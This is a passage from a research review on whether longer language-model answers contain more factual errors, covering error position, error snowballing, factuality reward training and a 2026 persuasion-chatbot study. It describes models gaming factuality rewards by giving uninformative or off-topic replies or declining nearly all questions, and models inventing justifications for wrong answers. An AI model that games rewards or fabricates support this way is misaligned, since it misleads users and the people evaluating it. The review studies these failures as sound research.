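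The other early findings conflicted. Zhao and colleagues cite Tu and colleagues (2024), who also found more errors in later text, and Wei and colleagues (2024), who saw accuracy decline over longer outputs. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations, but they studied models that describe images. Those models take their facts from a picture, so there is less reason to expect them to run out of true claims in the same way.

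Later work on images is inconclusive. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) found that hallucinations generally increased with length. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested eleven models and sorted each one's answers into five groups by length. When the models received all the evidence at once, accuracy rose from 55.8% for the shortest answers to 58.9% for the middle group, then fell to 40.8% for the longest. The paper attributes the initial rise to some of the added length being useful reasoning about the scene.

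When a model chooses how long its answers are, it is hard to tell whether length causes errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones, but a difficult question could easily make an answer both long and wrong. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by requesting answers of every length for every subject.

Comparing different models has a similar weakness. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured six models and saw a trade-off between accuracy and coverage only in the wordiest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On a set of broad factual questions, evidence supported 28.6% of its claims, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o mini, which made about a third fewer claims. Both figures are low partly because the evaluator accepted only claims supported by a limited set of retrieved documents. Among the other five models, those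 that wrote more weren't consistently less accurate.

Fiction offers a rough comparison, because writing a story doesn't use up true claims. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in long stories by language models and found that they increased roughly in proportion to length. That is some reason to think that length alone needn't raise the rate of errors, although contradicting an earlier chapter is a different kind of mistake from getting a date wrong.

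Nobody seems to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' controlled experiment on a newer model. A repeat would need some care, because asking for a certain length can change more than the length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that a prompt setting the length and structure of answers cut two models' hallucination rates from 83.6% and 72.8% to 12.3% and 14.8%. If a single false claim made a whole answer count as a hallucination, shorter answers would explain part of the drop. But a drop that large suggests that the prompt also changed which claims the models made. A good repeat would compare several requested lengths in otherwise identical prompts, as Zhao and colleagues did, and leave out the prompt that requests no length.

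### When short answers are less accurate

For some questions, asking for a short answer makes the response less reliable, although it should help if extra claims are less reliable. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, gave 17 models questions drawn from reliable and unreliable sources, including satirical news. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. No country had planned this, so a good answer has to reject the premise.

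Some instructions were neutral, and others asked for brevity, for instance by telling the model to answer in a few words. Asking for brevity made models worse at resisting misinformation. The effect was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, and the largest drop was 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim.

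This doesn't contradict facts exhaustion, because shortening an answer should improve accuracy only when the model can choose which claims to drop. A model writing a short biography can include only the safest facts, but a model that has to name a country can't leave the country out. Le Jeune and colleagues also scored whole answers rather than individual claims, so their results don't show whether longer answers contained other errors.

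Brevity also affects accuracy on reasoning problems, where the extra words can be steps of working rather than extra facts. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that limiting the length of answers raised large models' accuracy by 26 points on 115 exam problems. But these problems were selected from 1,485 because large models had done worse on them than small ones, so almost any change of prompt might have helped. The benefit also didn't appear on questions about a passage of text, and large models did worse when they had to give only the final answer than when they could write briefly.

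*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise, neutral and verbose prompts, with 50 answers for each, and scored how faithful the answers were to the retrieved documents they were based on. The concise prompt had a higher raw score than the verbose one, but the order reversed after a statistical adjustment for length, with 0.714 for concise answers and 0.824 for verbose ones. The concise prompt apparently scored well because it shortened answers, while making them less faithful than their length would predict. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the adjustment relies on estimates of how each prompt would perform at lengths it seldom produced.

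## Studies of where errors fall within a response

If a model gives its surest claims first and then runs short of true ones, errors should be more common towards the end of a long response. They often are, but this can also happen while the model still has well-supported claims left to make.

### Correct claims first

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured how neatly the true claims in a biography come before the false ones. They tried cutting each biography in two at different points and scored each cut:

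$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{supported share before the cut} + \text{unsupported share after it}}{2}$$

The best cut gives the biography's score, which is 1 if every true claim comes before every false one. Biographies by Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78. Stopping each one at its best cut would have raised accuracy from 45% to 82%, but left about 10 claims out of 44. (Finding that cut requires knowing which claims are true, so this is a ceiling on what stopping early could achieve.)

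A high score doesn't require a steady decline in accuracy. A biography of 44 claims would score about 0.80 if the first three were true and the other 41 were a random mix in which 40% were true. The averages imply that about a third of the claims after the best cut were accurate. In 37% of biographies, that cut came within the first tenth of the claims. This looks like the pattern in GPT-4o's biographies, where a short, very reliable opening came before many claims of roughly equal reliability.

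*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model is less sure of the claims it makes later in a response. The researchers turned each claim in ChatGPT's biographies into a question with an answer, then asked ChatGPT whether the answer was right. When they added "None of the above" as an option, ChatGPT stopped marking many of its true claims as right, especially those from late in a biography. ChatGPT therefore seems less certain of its later claims even when they are true, as facts exhaustion predicts.

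Some stronger models didn't follow this pattern. Their judgements of their own claims changed little with position, although the number of unsupported claims still rose. For Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, accuracy was also nearly constant across positions, so the additional errors came mainly from later sentences containing more claims, as a constant error rate would predict.

Tu and colleagues also gave models retrieved documents. Accuracy improved, but later sentences were still less accurate than earlier ones. A shortage of remembered facts is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of the decline, though a model can also run short of useful material in the documents.

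### The same facts, asked singly and together

A cleaner test fixes in advance which facts the model must give. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, from October 2025, does this with a test called SLAQ. For each topic, models answered five separate questions, such as when the First Punic War took place and who fought in it. They also received a single request to cover all five points. The test covered 600 topics, half from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and half from rarely viewed ones, and 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

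All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time. For around a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and the error was usually in the long answer.

Facts exhaustion can't explain that gap, because the hypothesis concerns which claims a model makes when it needs more of them, and here both formats require the same five claims. If a model dates a war correctly when asked about it alone but gets the date wrong in a longer answer, it has the fact available, and something about the longer task has interfered with recall.

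Some evidence from inside the models also supports this. In four small Qwen models, the researchers switched off components one at a time to see which ones each answer relied on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, its two answers relied on more similar sets of components than when it got the fact right in only one.

Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five points per position. Running out of true claims can't explain this decline either, because the models couldn't choose to put their weakest facts last. But the easiest questions may have come first, since OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them from Wikipedia articles and may have started with the most prominent facts. The study doesn't report results for shuffled questions, or short-form accuracy at each position.

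There is slight evidence that the later questions were harder. If all five were equally hard, models should have averaged at least 51% when answering them separately, unless being first in a list makes a question easier. Most models scored between 30% and 50%, so position probably doesn't account for the full 21 points, although the gap between the two formats remains.

The grading complicates the comparison with persuasion. A missing answer counted as wrong, and the long prompt asked for concise answers. A model that skipped the fifth question therefore lost accuracy without making a false claim, and some of the decline may come from such omissions. The models were also small and got at least half of the long-form facts wrong on average. Larger models may do better with five questions at once.

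### Runs of right and wrong answers

The same study found that right and wrong answers came in runs. Accuracy was 45% when the previous answer was right and 57% after four correct answers in a row. It was 30% when the previous answer was wrong and 24% after three errors. The researchers call this momentum and take it as evidence that errors lead to more errors.

Runs like these would appear even if no answer affected the next. A model that has just answered four questions correctly is probably a stronger model, or is writing about a familiar topic, and so is likely to get the fifth right as well. Suppose that half the long answers come from easy combinations of model and topic, with a 60% chance of getting each fact right, and half from hard ones, with a 20% chance:

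| Preceding answers | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Last four right | 57% | 60% |
| Last one right | 45% | 50% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | about 25% |

The example involves no momentum, yet it comes within five points of every figure. Some momentum may exist, but these averages can't establish it. To test for it, researchers would need to compare answers by the same model on equally difficult topics, or change an early answer and see what happens to the later ones.

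### How errors snowball

There is better evidence that one error leads to another in a different kind of task. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through steps. GPT-4 wrongly answered no when asked whether 9677 is prime, then justified this by writing that 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no.

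Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 identified 87% of its false justifications as wrong when shown them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%. Those errors came from the models generating support for an answer they had already given, not from missing knowledge.

A persuasive chatbot may have a similar problem from its first message, because its instructions fix the conclusion before it has gathered any evidence. It could then cite a statistic that it would reject if asked about it separately. But a political position isn't a factual error and often has plenty of true evidence behind it, so the chatbot probably has less need to invent support than a model in the prime-number case.

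Chakrabarti looked for snowballing in ordinary factual writing. Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, answered open-ended questions, and a version of Claude with web search checked their claims. The measure was a relative risk:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{unsupported claim after an unsupported one})}{P(\text{unsupported claim after a supported one})}$$

A value of 1 would mean that an unsupported claim is no more likely after another one. To control for topic difficulty, Chakrabarti kept only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims:

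| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

Without that restriction, the relative risk rose from 1.28 to 2.85.

Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, but the table gives only limited support for this. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference between the chance of an error after an unsupported claim and the chance after a supported one hardly changes. The relative risk rises because the larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, which shrinks the denominator. Calculating the ratio for supported claims instead reverses the trend over that range. In the 1.7-billion model, a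 supported claim was 1.6 times as likely after another supported claim as after an unsupported one, compared with 1.4 times in the 8-billion model. The largest of the four models was also the least likely to make an error after either kind of claim.

The control for difficulty is also only partial, because a response with one error in twenty claims and a response with nineteen both count as mixed. Suppose that half of the 8-billion model's claims came from responses with a 15% error rate and half from responses with a 60% error rate, and that no error influenced another. The chance of an unsupported claim would then be 29% after a supported claim and 51% after an unsupported one, almost exactly as in the table.

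The paper also reports an experiment in which a larger model scored a smaller model's possible next words as the smaller model wrote. Where the two models' scores differed sharply, the system steered the smaller model away from words on which the difference was unusually large or small. Unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74% across six models. But the steering continued throughout the response, so it could have improved the later claims directly, even if earlier errors had no effect on them.

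A narrower version changed only the words between two consecutive unsupported claims, and prevented 21–60% of the second errors. Chakrabarti selected only cases where the second claim was false, so generating it again without the intervention would also have produced some true claims. The result is therefore not direct evidence that one error causes the next. The table suggests that the 8-billion-parameter model gets about half its claims right after an error, whereas the intervention prevented only 33–39% of the second errors. The selected responses contained runs of errors, though, so regenerating the claims might have produced fewer true ones than usual. A comparison with plain regeneration would show how much the steering itself contributed.

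### Why the findings seem to conflict

Zhao and colleagues found that error propagation was weak, with a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims in GPT-4o's biographies. A relative risk of 1.71 sounds much stronger, but the two figures are on different scales. For a long series of zeros and ones, the correlation between neighbours is roughly the difference between the two chances in Chakrabarti's table:

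$$r_1 \approx P(\text{error after an error}) - P(\text{error after no error})$$

A correlation of 0.1 means that an error is about ten percentage points more likely after another error than after a correct claim. If 9% of claims are wrong overall, the two chances are about 18% and 8%. That is a relative risk of about 2.2, higher than for any of the Qwen3 models in the table. It is still reasonable to call the effect weak, since more than four-fifths of the errors would follow a correct claim.

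Measured as a difference, propagation is ten points in GPT-4o, about half the 20 or 21 points in the three larger Qwen3 models. GPT-4o is presumably much larger than any of them, so this comparison doesn't suggest that propagation gets stronger with size.

Some of the gap may come from how the studies handle differences in difficulty. Zhao and colleagues subtracted each biography's own average error rate, which removes most of the effect of some people being harder to write about than others. Chakrabarti pooled claims from different responses. The studies also used different tasks, and biographies have a more predictable structure than answers to open-ended questions.

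How the models picked words doesn't seem to explain the clustering. GPT-4o always used the most likely next word, while the Qwen3 models usually sampled at random. Chakrabarti repeated the analysis on 32 prompts without random sampling, and the relative risk stayed above 1 at every model size. It no longer rose steadily with size, but peaked at 2.14 for the 4-billion-parameter model and was 1.79 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

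The studies also examined different kinds of error. Zhao and colleagues planted small mistakes that little else in a biography depended on, while Zhang and colleagues studied wrong answers that the rest of the response had to support. Both results can easily be right, because an error probably spreads when later claims depend on it and has little effect otherwise.

### What clusters of errors can mean

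Errors can cluster near the end of a response for different reasons. Suppose six of a chatbot's last ten claims about housing are false. The chatbot may have used up its good evidence. It may have moved on to a subtopic it knows little about, such as rent control in Sweden, where its first claim would have been no better than its last. Or it may have invented a Swedish study and then described the study's methods and findings. The invented study is the only one of these cases in which one error causes another.

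Researchers could help separate these causes by asking the same model about its claims again in a new session, without the earlier text. They would take claims from early and late in many responses and turn each into a neutral question. For example, they might ask "When did Sweden introduce rent control?" without including the date the model gave.

| Cause of the late errors | Late claims, asked afresh | A further test |
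|---|---|---|
| A spent stock of good claims | Still less accurate than early ones | Asking for fewer claims on the same subtopic restores accuracy |
| A hard subtopic | Still less accurate than early ones | Errors move to the start if the subtopic comes first |
| A false premise carried forward | More accurate than in the response | Correcting the premise removes the errors that follow |
| Difficulty handling a long response | More accurate than in the response | Errors remain after the premise is corrected |

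The new session separates errors caused by weak knowledge (the first two rows) from errors caused by the earlier text. Changing the order or number of claims then helps distinguish a model that has run out of true claims from one that has reached a hard subtopic.

The researchers should ask again about true claims as well as false ones. A model's answers vary, so on a second attempt some false claims would come out right by chance and some true ones would come out wrong. If late claims were 70% accurate in both the original responses and new sessions, the earlier text probably did not make them less accurate. If late claims rose to 90% in new sessions while early claims stayed at 90%, the model could recall the facts, but something in the original response lowered its accuracy.

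Open questions are better than yes-or-no questions for testing whether a model recognises its mistakes. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the right response was always to reject the claim, so a model that tended to answer no would have seemed to recognise its mistakes. Invented studies need a different question, because asking what a study found assumes that it exists. One option is to ask the model for any evidence on the point and check whether it names the same study again.

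Researchers could take the claims from the newer GPT-4o's sixth messages in the 2025 persuasion experiments and ask the model about them again, without the information prompt or an opponent to persuade. If its answers were just as unreliable, the cause could still be either that it had run out of true claims or that it was being asked for obscure facts. If it got most of them right, the conversation or the prompt would be at fault, and a search tool that supplied more facts might do little to reduce the errors.

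## Training models to make many true claims

Hackenburg and colleagues picked persuasive replies with a reward model whose scores did not depend on accuracy. Other researchers have trained models with rewards that do, mostly on neutral factual questions. This kind of training adds few new facts, so if a trained model makes more claims and no larger share of them are false, it probably had more true claims available before the training than it was making.

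### A reward for accuracy and detail

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it answers factual questions. They began with supervised fine-tuning, using the most accurate of ten replies that the model itself had written to each question. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely in future. The score was

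$$\text{reward} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu R$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the reply and $F$ is the number that VeriScore, the automatic checker, finds support for on the web. The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, but because it is logarithmic, each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. $R$ is 1 if a language model picks the reply over one by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count.

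Rewarding a model only for precision would encourage very short replies, because stating one fact correctly is much easier than stating fifty. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models in its experiments commonly avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. The researchers tried rewards meant to restore detail, including one based on the number of claims, and found a trade-off between the number of claims and accuracy.

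### When one more claim pays

The formula shows how reliable a claim must be before adding it raises the reward. Suppose the model could add one claim that has a chance $p$ of being true, and that the checker makes no mistakes. The first term then goes from $F/(T+1)$ to an expected $(F+p)/(T+2)$. If $P$ stands for $F/(T+1)$, that is a change of $(p-P)/(T+2)$. The second term rises only if the claim is true, so its expected gain is $\lambda p \ln\frac{F+2}{F+1}$. Together the two changes come to zero when

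$$p = \frac{P}{1 + \lambda (T+2) \ln\frac{F+2}{F+1}}$$

A claim with a better chance than this raises the first two terms on average, and one with a worse chance lowers them. (Relevance could tip the balance either way.) For a reply with 20 claims, 16 of them true, the break-even chances are:

| Reward | Break-even chance of being true |
|---|---|
| Precision only ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.76 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.75 |
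| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.68 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.34 |
| Number of claims only | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0$ the break-even chance is $P$, so the model gains by dropping almost any claim that is less reliable than its average. The break-even chance is slightly below the reply's actual precision of 80% because of the 1 in the denominator. Amatya and colleagues point out that the 1 also gives longer replies a small advantage. At 80% precision, a reply with ten claims scores 0.73 and one with forty scores 0.78.

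In the earlier example of thirty claims, a model that maximised the first two terms would stop after the ten strongest claims if $\lambda$ were 0 or 0.01, and after twenty if it were 0.1. It would make all thirty only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.35. If the reward only counted claims, the model would always make all thirty, and would score higher by inventing more.

Because the bar depends on $P$, it rises as the model improves. If a long reply is 95% accurate, adding a claim with a 90% chance of being true lowers its precision on average, even though many readers would want that claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this with a reward that gives one point for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, true or false. If the penalty is 0.7, any claim with a better than 70% chance of being true raises the expected reward, however accurate the rest of the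 reply is. The paper warns that without the penalty, a model could raise its reward by making many claims, including incorrect ones.

In practice, $p$ is the chance that the checker accepts the claim. VeriScore rejects some true claims, so training may also steer a model towards facts that are easy to find online.

### More true claims and fewer false ones

Chen and colleagues compared several settings of the weights. The figures below are averages over six sets of questions, so precision doesn't exactly match the ratio of the counts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the untrained model's.

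| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | (50%) |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

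The paper's main model was trained for precision and relevance, with $\lambda = 0$. Its precision rose by 23 points and it made 23% more supported claims, even though its total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40. Leaving out doubtful claims could not by itself have increased the number of supported ones, so the model must have replaced some false claims with true ones.

The version with all three terms and $\lambda = 0.01$ made 45.6 claims per reply, exactly as many as the untrained model, but only 12.8 were unsupported, compared with 22.1 for the untrained model. So the untrained model's errors weren't caused by making more claims than it could get right.

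Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 increased the total to about 61 claims. Compared with the main model, this version made 15.2 more supported claims and 6.2 more unsupported ones, a marginal error rate of 29%. The main model's error rate, calculated from the same counts, was 27%. The number of claims rose by about half while the error rate barely changed. On its face, this is evidence against facts exhaustion.

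The lower win rate at $\lambda = 0.1$ suggests that the model managed this partly by returning to general, less pertinent statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues found the same drift when they rewarded detail without relevance. A model that runs short of facts about one lawyer may still have many about the law, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o was more accurate when it could spread the same number of words over two topics.

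Padding probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the main model made more supported claims and GPT-4o still slightly preferred its replies. But it may explain some of the most striking results. On Factory, a set of especially hard questions, the main model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 and its precision rose from 22% to 55%, but its win rate was only 47%.

No people checked the claims in this study. Chen and colleagues used different language models inside the checker for training and for the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned one checker's quirks. But both versions of the checker relied on the same method and on web search.

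### A reproduction on a tenth of the budget

Amatya and colleagues repeated the training and found much smaller effects:

| Questions | Precision, original study | Precision, reproduction | Supported claims, original study | Supported claims, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact (general questions) | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

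Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points, about a tenth of the published gains, and the number of supported claims fell.

But the reproduction was much smaller, running for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so reinforcement learning had barely begun to work. Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the run as a test of what a tenth of the training budget can achieve, not as a test of the method.

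The first run also left the relevance term out of the reward by mistake. A repeat run with the full reward gave a precision of 34.2% on biographies (35.1% for the untrained model) and 62.4% on Alpaca-Fact (61.8% for the untrained model). Neither difference was statistically significant. Each version was trained only once, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

The fall in supported claims probably came from the supervised stage. In the original study, that stage alone cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 29.0. In the reproduction, the supervised stage cut them from 12.0 to 10.3 on biographies, and reinforcement learning left them at about 10. A longer run might have reversed the fall, but nobody has shown this independently.

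Even this short training made the model attempt more questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It declined 81% of the questions before training and only 41% after. Per thousand questions, it attempted about 398 more and got 18 more right, so about 95% of the extra answers were wrong. Most of this change, too, came from the supervised stage. Training meant to make long answers more accurate can therefore make a model much more likely to guess when asked for a single fact.

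Off-topic facts also appeared again. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model from the first run said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The reply scored 0.93 on the precision term. A good relevance score would have added only 0.1, so the reward did little to keep the model on the subject.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also tested this type of reward, as a baseline for its own method. For Llama 3.1 8B, precision stayed at about 63%, while recall rose from 68% to 81%. Recall here is the number of supported claims as a share of a target number, capped at 100%. For Qwen3 8B, neither figure changed much. Researchers often put less effort into tuning a baseline than their own method, so this isn't a full replication either. But Llama did make more true claims without becoming less accurate, though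 it didn't show the large gain in precision.

### Rewards for facts the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built their reward from facts the model had already stated correctly. They had a Qwen2.5 model answer each training question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and kept the important supported ones as a checklist of about eleven facts. During training, the model earned points for including facts from the checklist and for not contradicting them. A second model scored the truthfulness of every claim, including any not on the checklist. Other parts of the reward encouraged readable answers and penalised very long ones.

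The study gives recall instead of claim counts, with a target of 64 claims for LongFact and Factory questions and 32 for LongWiki. Multiplying recall by the target gives a minimum for the average number of supported claims, since claims beyond the target don't count. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter models:

| Starting model and questions | Supported claims, at least | Precision |
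|---|---|---|
| Assistant model, LongFact | 26 → 44 | 78.8% → 80.8% |
| Assistant model, LongWiki | 18 → 23 | 54.8% → 58.0% |
| Assistant model, Factory | 12 → 19 | 38.8% → 39.8% |
| Pretrained model, LongFact | 39 → 50 | 68.5% → 70.4% |
| Pretrained model, LongWiki | 21 → 22 | 43.5% → 55.2% |

The assistant model, which had already been through ordinary post-training, made about two-thirds more supported claims on LongFact with slightly better precision. Dividing supported claims by precision gives a rough estimate of the total claims per reply. By that estimate, errors rose from about 7 to 10 per reply, but about 16% of the extra claims were wrong, compared with 21% of the original ones. The extra claims therefore seem to have been at least as reliable as the original ones.

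The test questions did not overlap with the training questions, and Li and colleagues designed the method to make a model express facts it has already learned, not to teach it new ones. The assistant model had apparently been stopping well before it ran out of true claims.

Pushing harder for coverage still had a cost. Li and colleagues trained the pretrained 14-billion-parameter model with different mixtures of the rewards. These are its results on Factory, with error counts estimated in the same way:

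| Reward for factual content | Supported claims, at least | Precision | Errors, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 16 | 26.6% | 43 |
| Truthfulness only | 16 | 49.2% | 16 |
| Both, in the best mixture | 19 | 35.0% | 35 |

The model trained only on the checklist made about 27 more claims than the one trained only for truthfulness, and on average none of the additional claims was true. In a similar comparison on LongWiki, the model made about ten more supported claims and 25 more errors, so roughly 70% of the additional claims were wrong. These models started with the same knowledge, so the results look much like what one would expect if a model could make only a limited number of true claims in answer to a hard question.

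The limit isn't fixed, since the best mixture reached 19 supported claims on Factory. The rewards may have changed the kinds of claims the models made as well as the number. Still, the same training method produced evidence that a model can have unused true claims on easier questions and run short of them on harder ones.

Rewarding a model for making more claims doesn't necessarily lead to a flood of errors if the reward also covers accuracy. In a comparison that started from a different version of the model, Li and colleagues added the number of claims to a reward for precision. On LongFact, this raised supported claims per reply from 26 to at least 42 and lowered precision from 78.0% to 75.7%, compared with rewarding precision alone. The error rate among the additional claims was about 28%, a little higher than the 22% with the precision reward alone but far below the rates in most of the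 persuasion experiments.

### Leaving out the doubtful parts

In Luo and colleagues' own method, the model first reasons about the question and labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable. It then writes an answer based on the reliable steps.

To create training examples, the researchers checked the model's existing reasoning with VeriScore and labelled a step reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answers to remove or soften anything that depended on unreliable steps. This raised the answers' average precision from 68% to 80%. In a check of 1,000 examples, GPT-5 found that 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer, so the training supplied little new information about the world.

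| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

Luo and colleagues give recall as a share of a target number of supported claims, which varies between sets of questions, and do not report the number of claims per answer. For the Qwen models, the training largely filtered out claims. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers became 61% shorter, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Its recall fell by only one point, so it seems to have lost few true claims that counted towards the target. It may have lost others, because supported claims beyond the target do not raise the score.

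Llama's recall rose by 11 points, and a filter alone can't raise recall. Luo and colleagues had to teach the Llama models to reason first, and writing out possible facts before answering may have helped this model recall more of them.

The researchers also tested whether the labels controlled the answers. The model wrote longer answers when they changed some labels from unreliable to reliable, and shorter ones when they did the reverse. So the trained model's own estimates of reliability affect how much it includes. It learned this through special training, though, and an ordinary chatbot might not use such estimates nearly as much.

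The threshold for the labels involves the same trade-off as the one in Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme, where a higher threshold goes with a larger penalty for mistakes. Luo and colleagues got the best combined score for precision and recall with a threshold of about 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.4, a false step would count against an answer two-thirds as much as a true step counts for it. A threshold above 0.5 suits anyone who thinks a false claim does more harm than a true one does good, and who accepts less detailed answers.

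### Better choices or a larger stock

Training could raise accuracy by teaching a model to stop sooner, by improving which claims it chooses, or by adding to the claims it can state reliably. It can easily make a model stop sooner by accident. The model trained with FAITH, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, had the highest precision of any model on biographies, at 37%, but its one-sentence replies averaged only 0.4 supported claims. A third method, KnowRL, gives two points for a correct answer, one for declining and minus one for a wrong answer, so declining scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds. In several of the reproduction's runs, though not the one that followed the published recipe, the trained model declined at least 97% of questions.

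A better choice of claims fits the best results well. Stopping sooner can't explain them, because the models in those studies made more true claims than before. Amatya and colleagues found some independent support for better choice when they tested a model released with FactAlign, a 2024 method. It made almost as many claims as its starting model (45 instead of 46), but supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The improvement is modest, and Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce it when they trained a smaller model themselves without part of the original data.

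It is harder to tell whether training also makes more facts available. None of the three main methods was designed to teach facts about the test subjects, but learning to reason before answering might help a model recall facts it would otherwise miss. But reasoning doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, made fewer supported claims than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3 (27.0 versus 30.7), and was less precise (45% versus 55%).

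Training might increase the number of true claims a model makes by helping it recall more facts or by improving its choice of which facts to state. To distinguish these effects, researchers could take the true claims that appear only after training and ask the untrained model a neutral question about each. If it answered most of them correctly, it could already recall those facts, and training had improved its choice of which to state. If it usually failed even after several attempts, training had helped it recall more facts. Researchers would need to exclude off-topic claims, since a model asked about a garden designer could add true claims about gardening without having learned anything about the designer.

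The most useful finding for the persuasion experiments is that a high error rate doesn't show that a model has run out of true claims. The untrained Llama model got about half of its claims wrong while it still had better ones available, and GPT-4o may have done the same under the information prompt. The training studies used much smaller models and neutral questions, though, so a chatbot that has to argue one side may have fewer true claims to use. Researchers could test this directly by adding a penalty for false claims to the reward model for persuasion and checking whether a chatbot could still make around 25 claims per conversation with fewer errors.

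## Measurements of 2026 models

The experiments on length and persuasion mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models probably know more facts, so they should be able to make more claims before their accuracy falls. Facts exhaustion could therefore affect GPT-4o but make little difference to a 2026 chatbot that makes ten claims. It is harder to predict what happens when someone pushes the newer model to make thirty.

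### The same prompt with a newer model

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their experiment to test warning labels, but it also gives the most direct comparison with 2025. In late July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. The chatbot received the 2025 information prompt word for word. One group saw no label, another saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw that notice and a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds.

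Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 points with the AI notice and 6.3 points when people also knew the chatbot's purpose. (These are changes from before the conversation to after it. The 2025 effects were differences from a control group, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.)

The chatbot made 12,681 claims, and the automatic fact-checking pipeline from 2025 rated 95.7% of them accurate (95% confidence interval 95.3% to 96.1%). Averaged by conversation, like the 2025 figures, accuracy was 96.2%. The pipeline rated every claim accurate in 1,081 of the 1,448 conversations that contained claims.

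About 70% of the claims scored 90 or more out of 100, and another 26% passed with scores between 51 and 89. The remaining 4.3%, which count as errors, include many that scored exactly 50, so the true error rate could be lower. However, some of the claims that passed with middling scores may be partly wrong.

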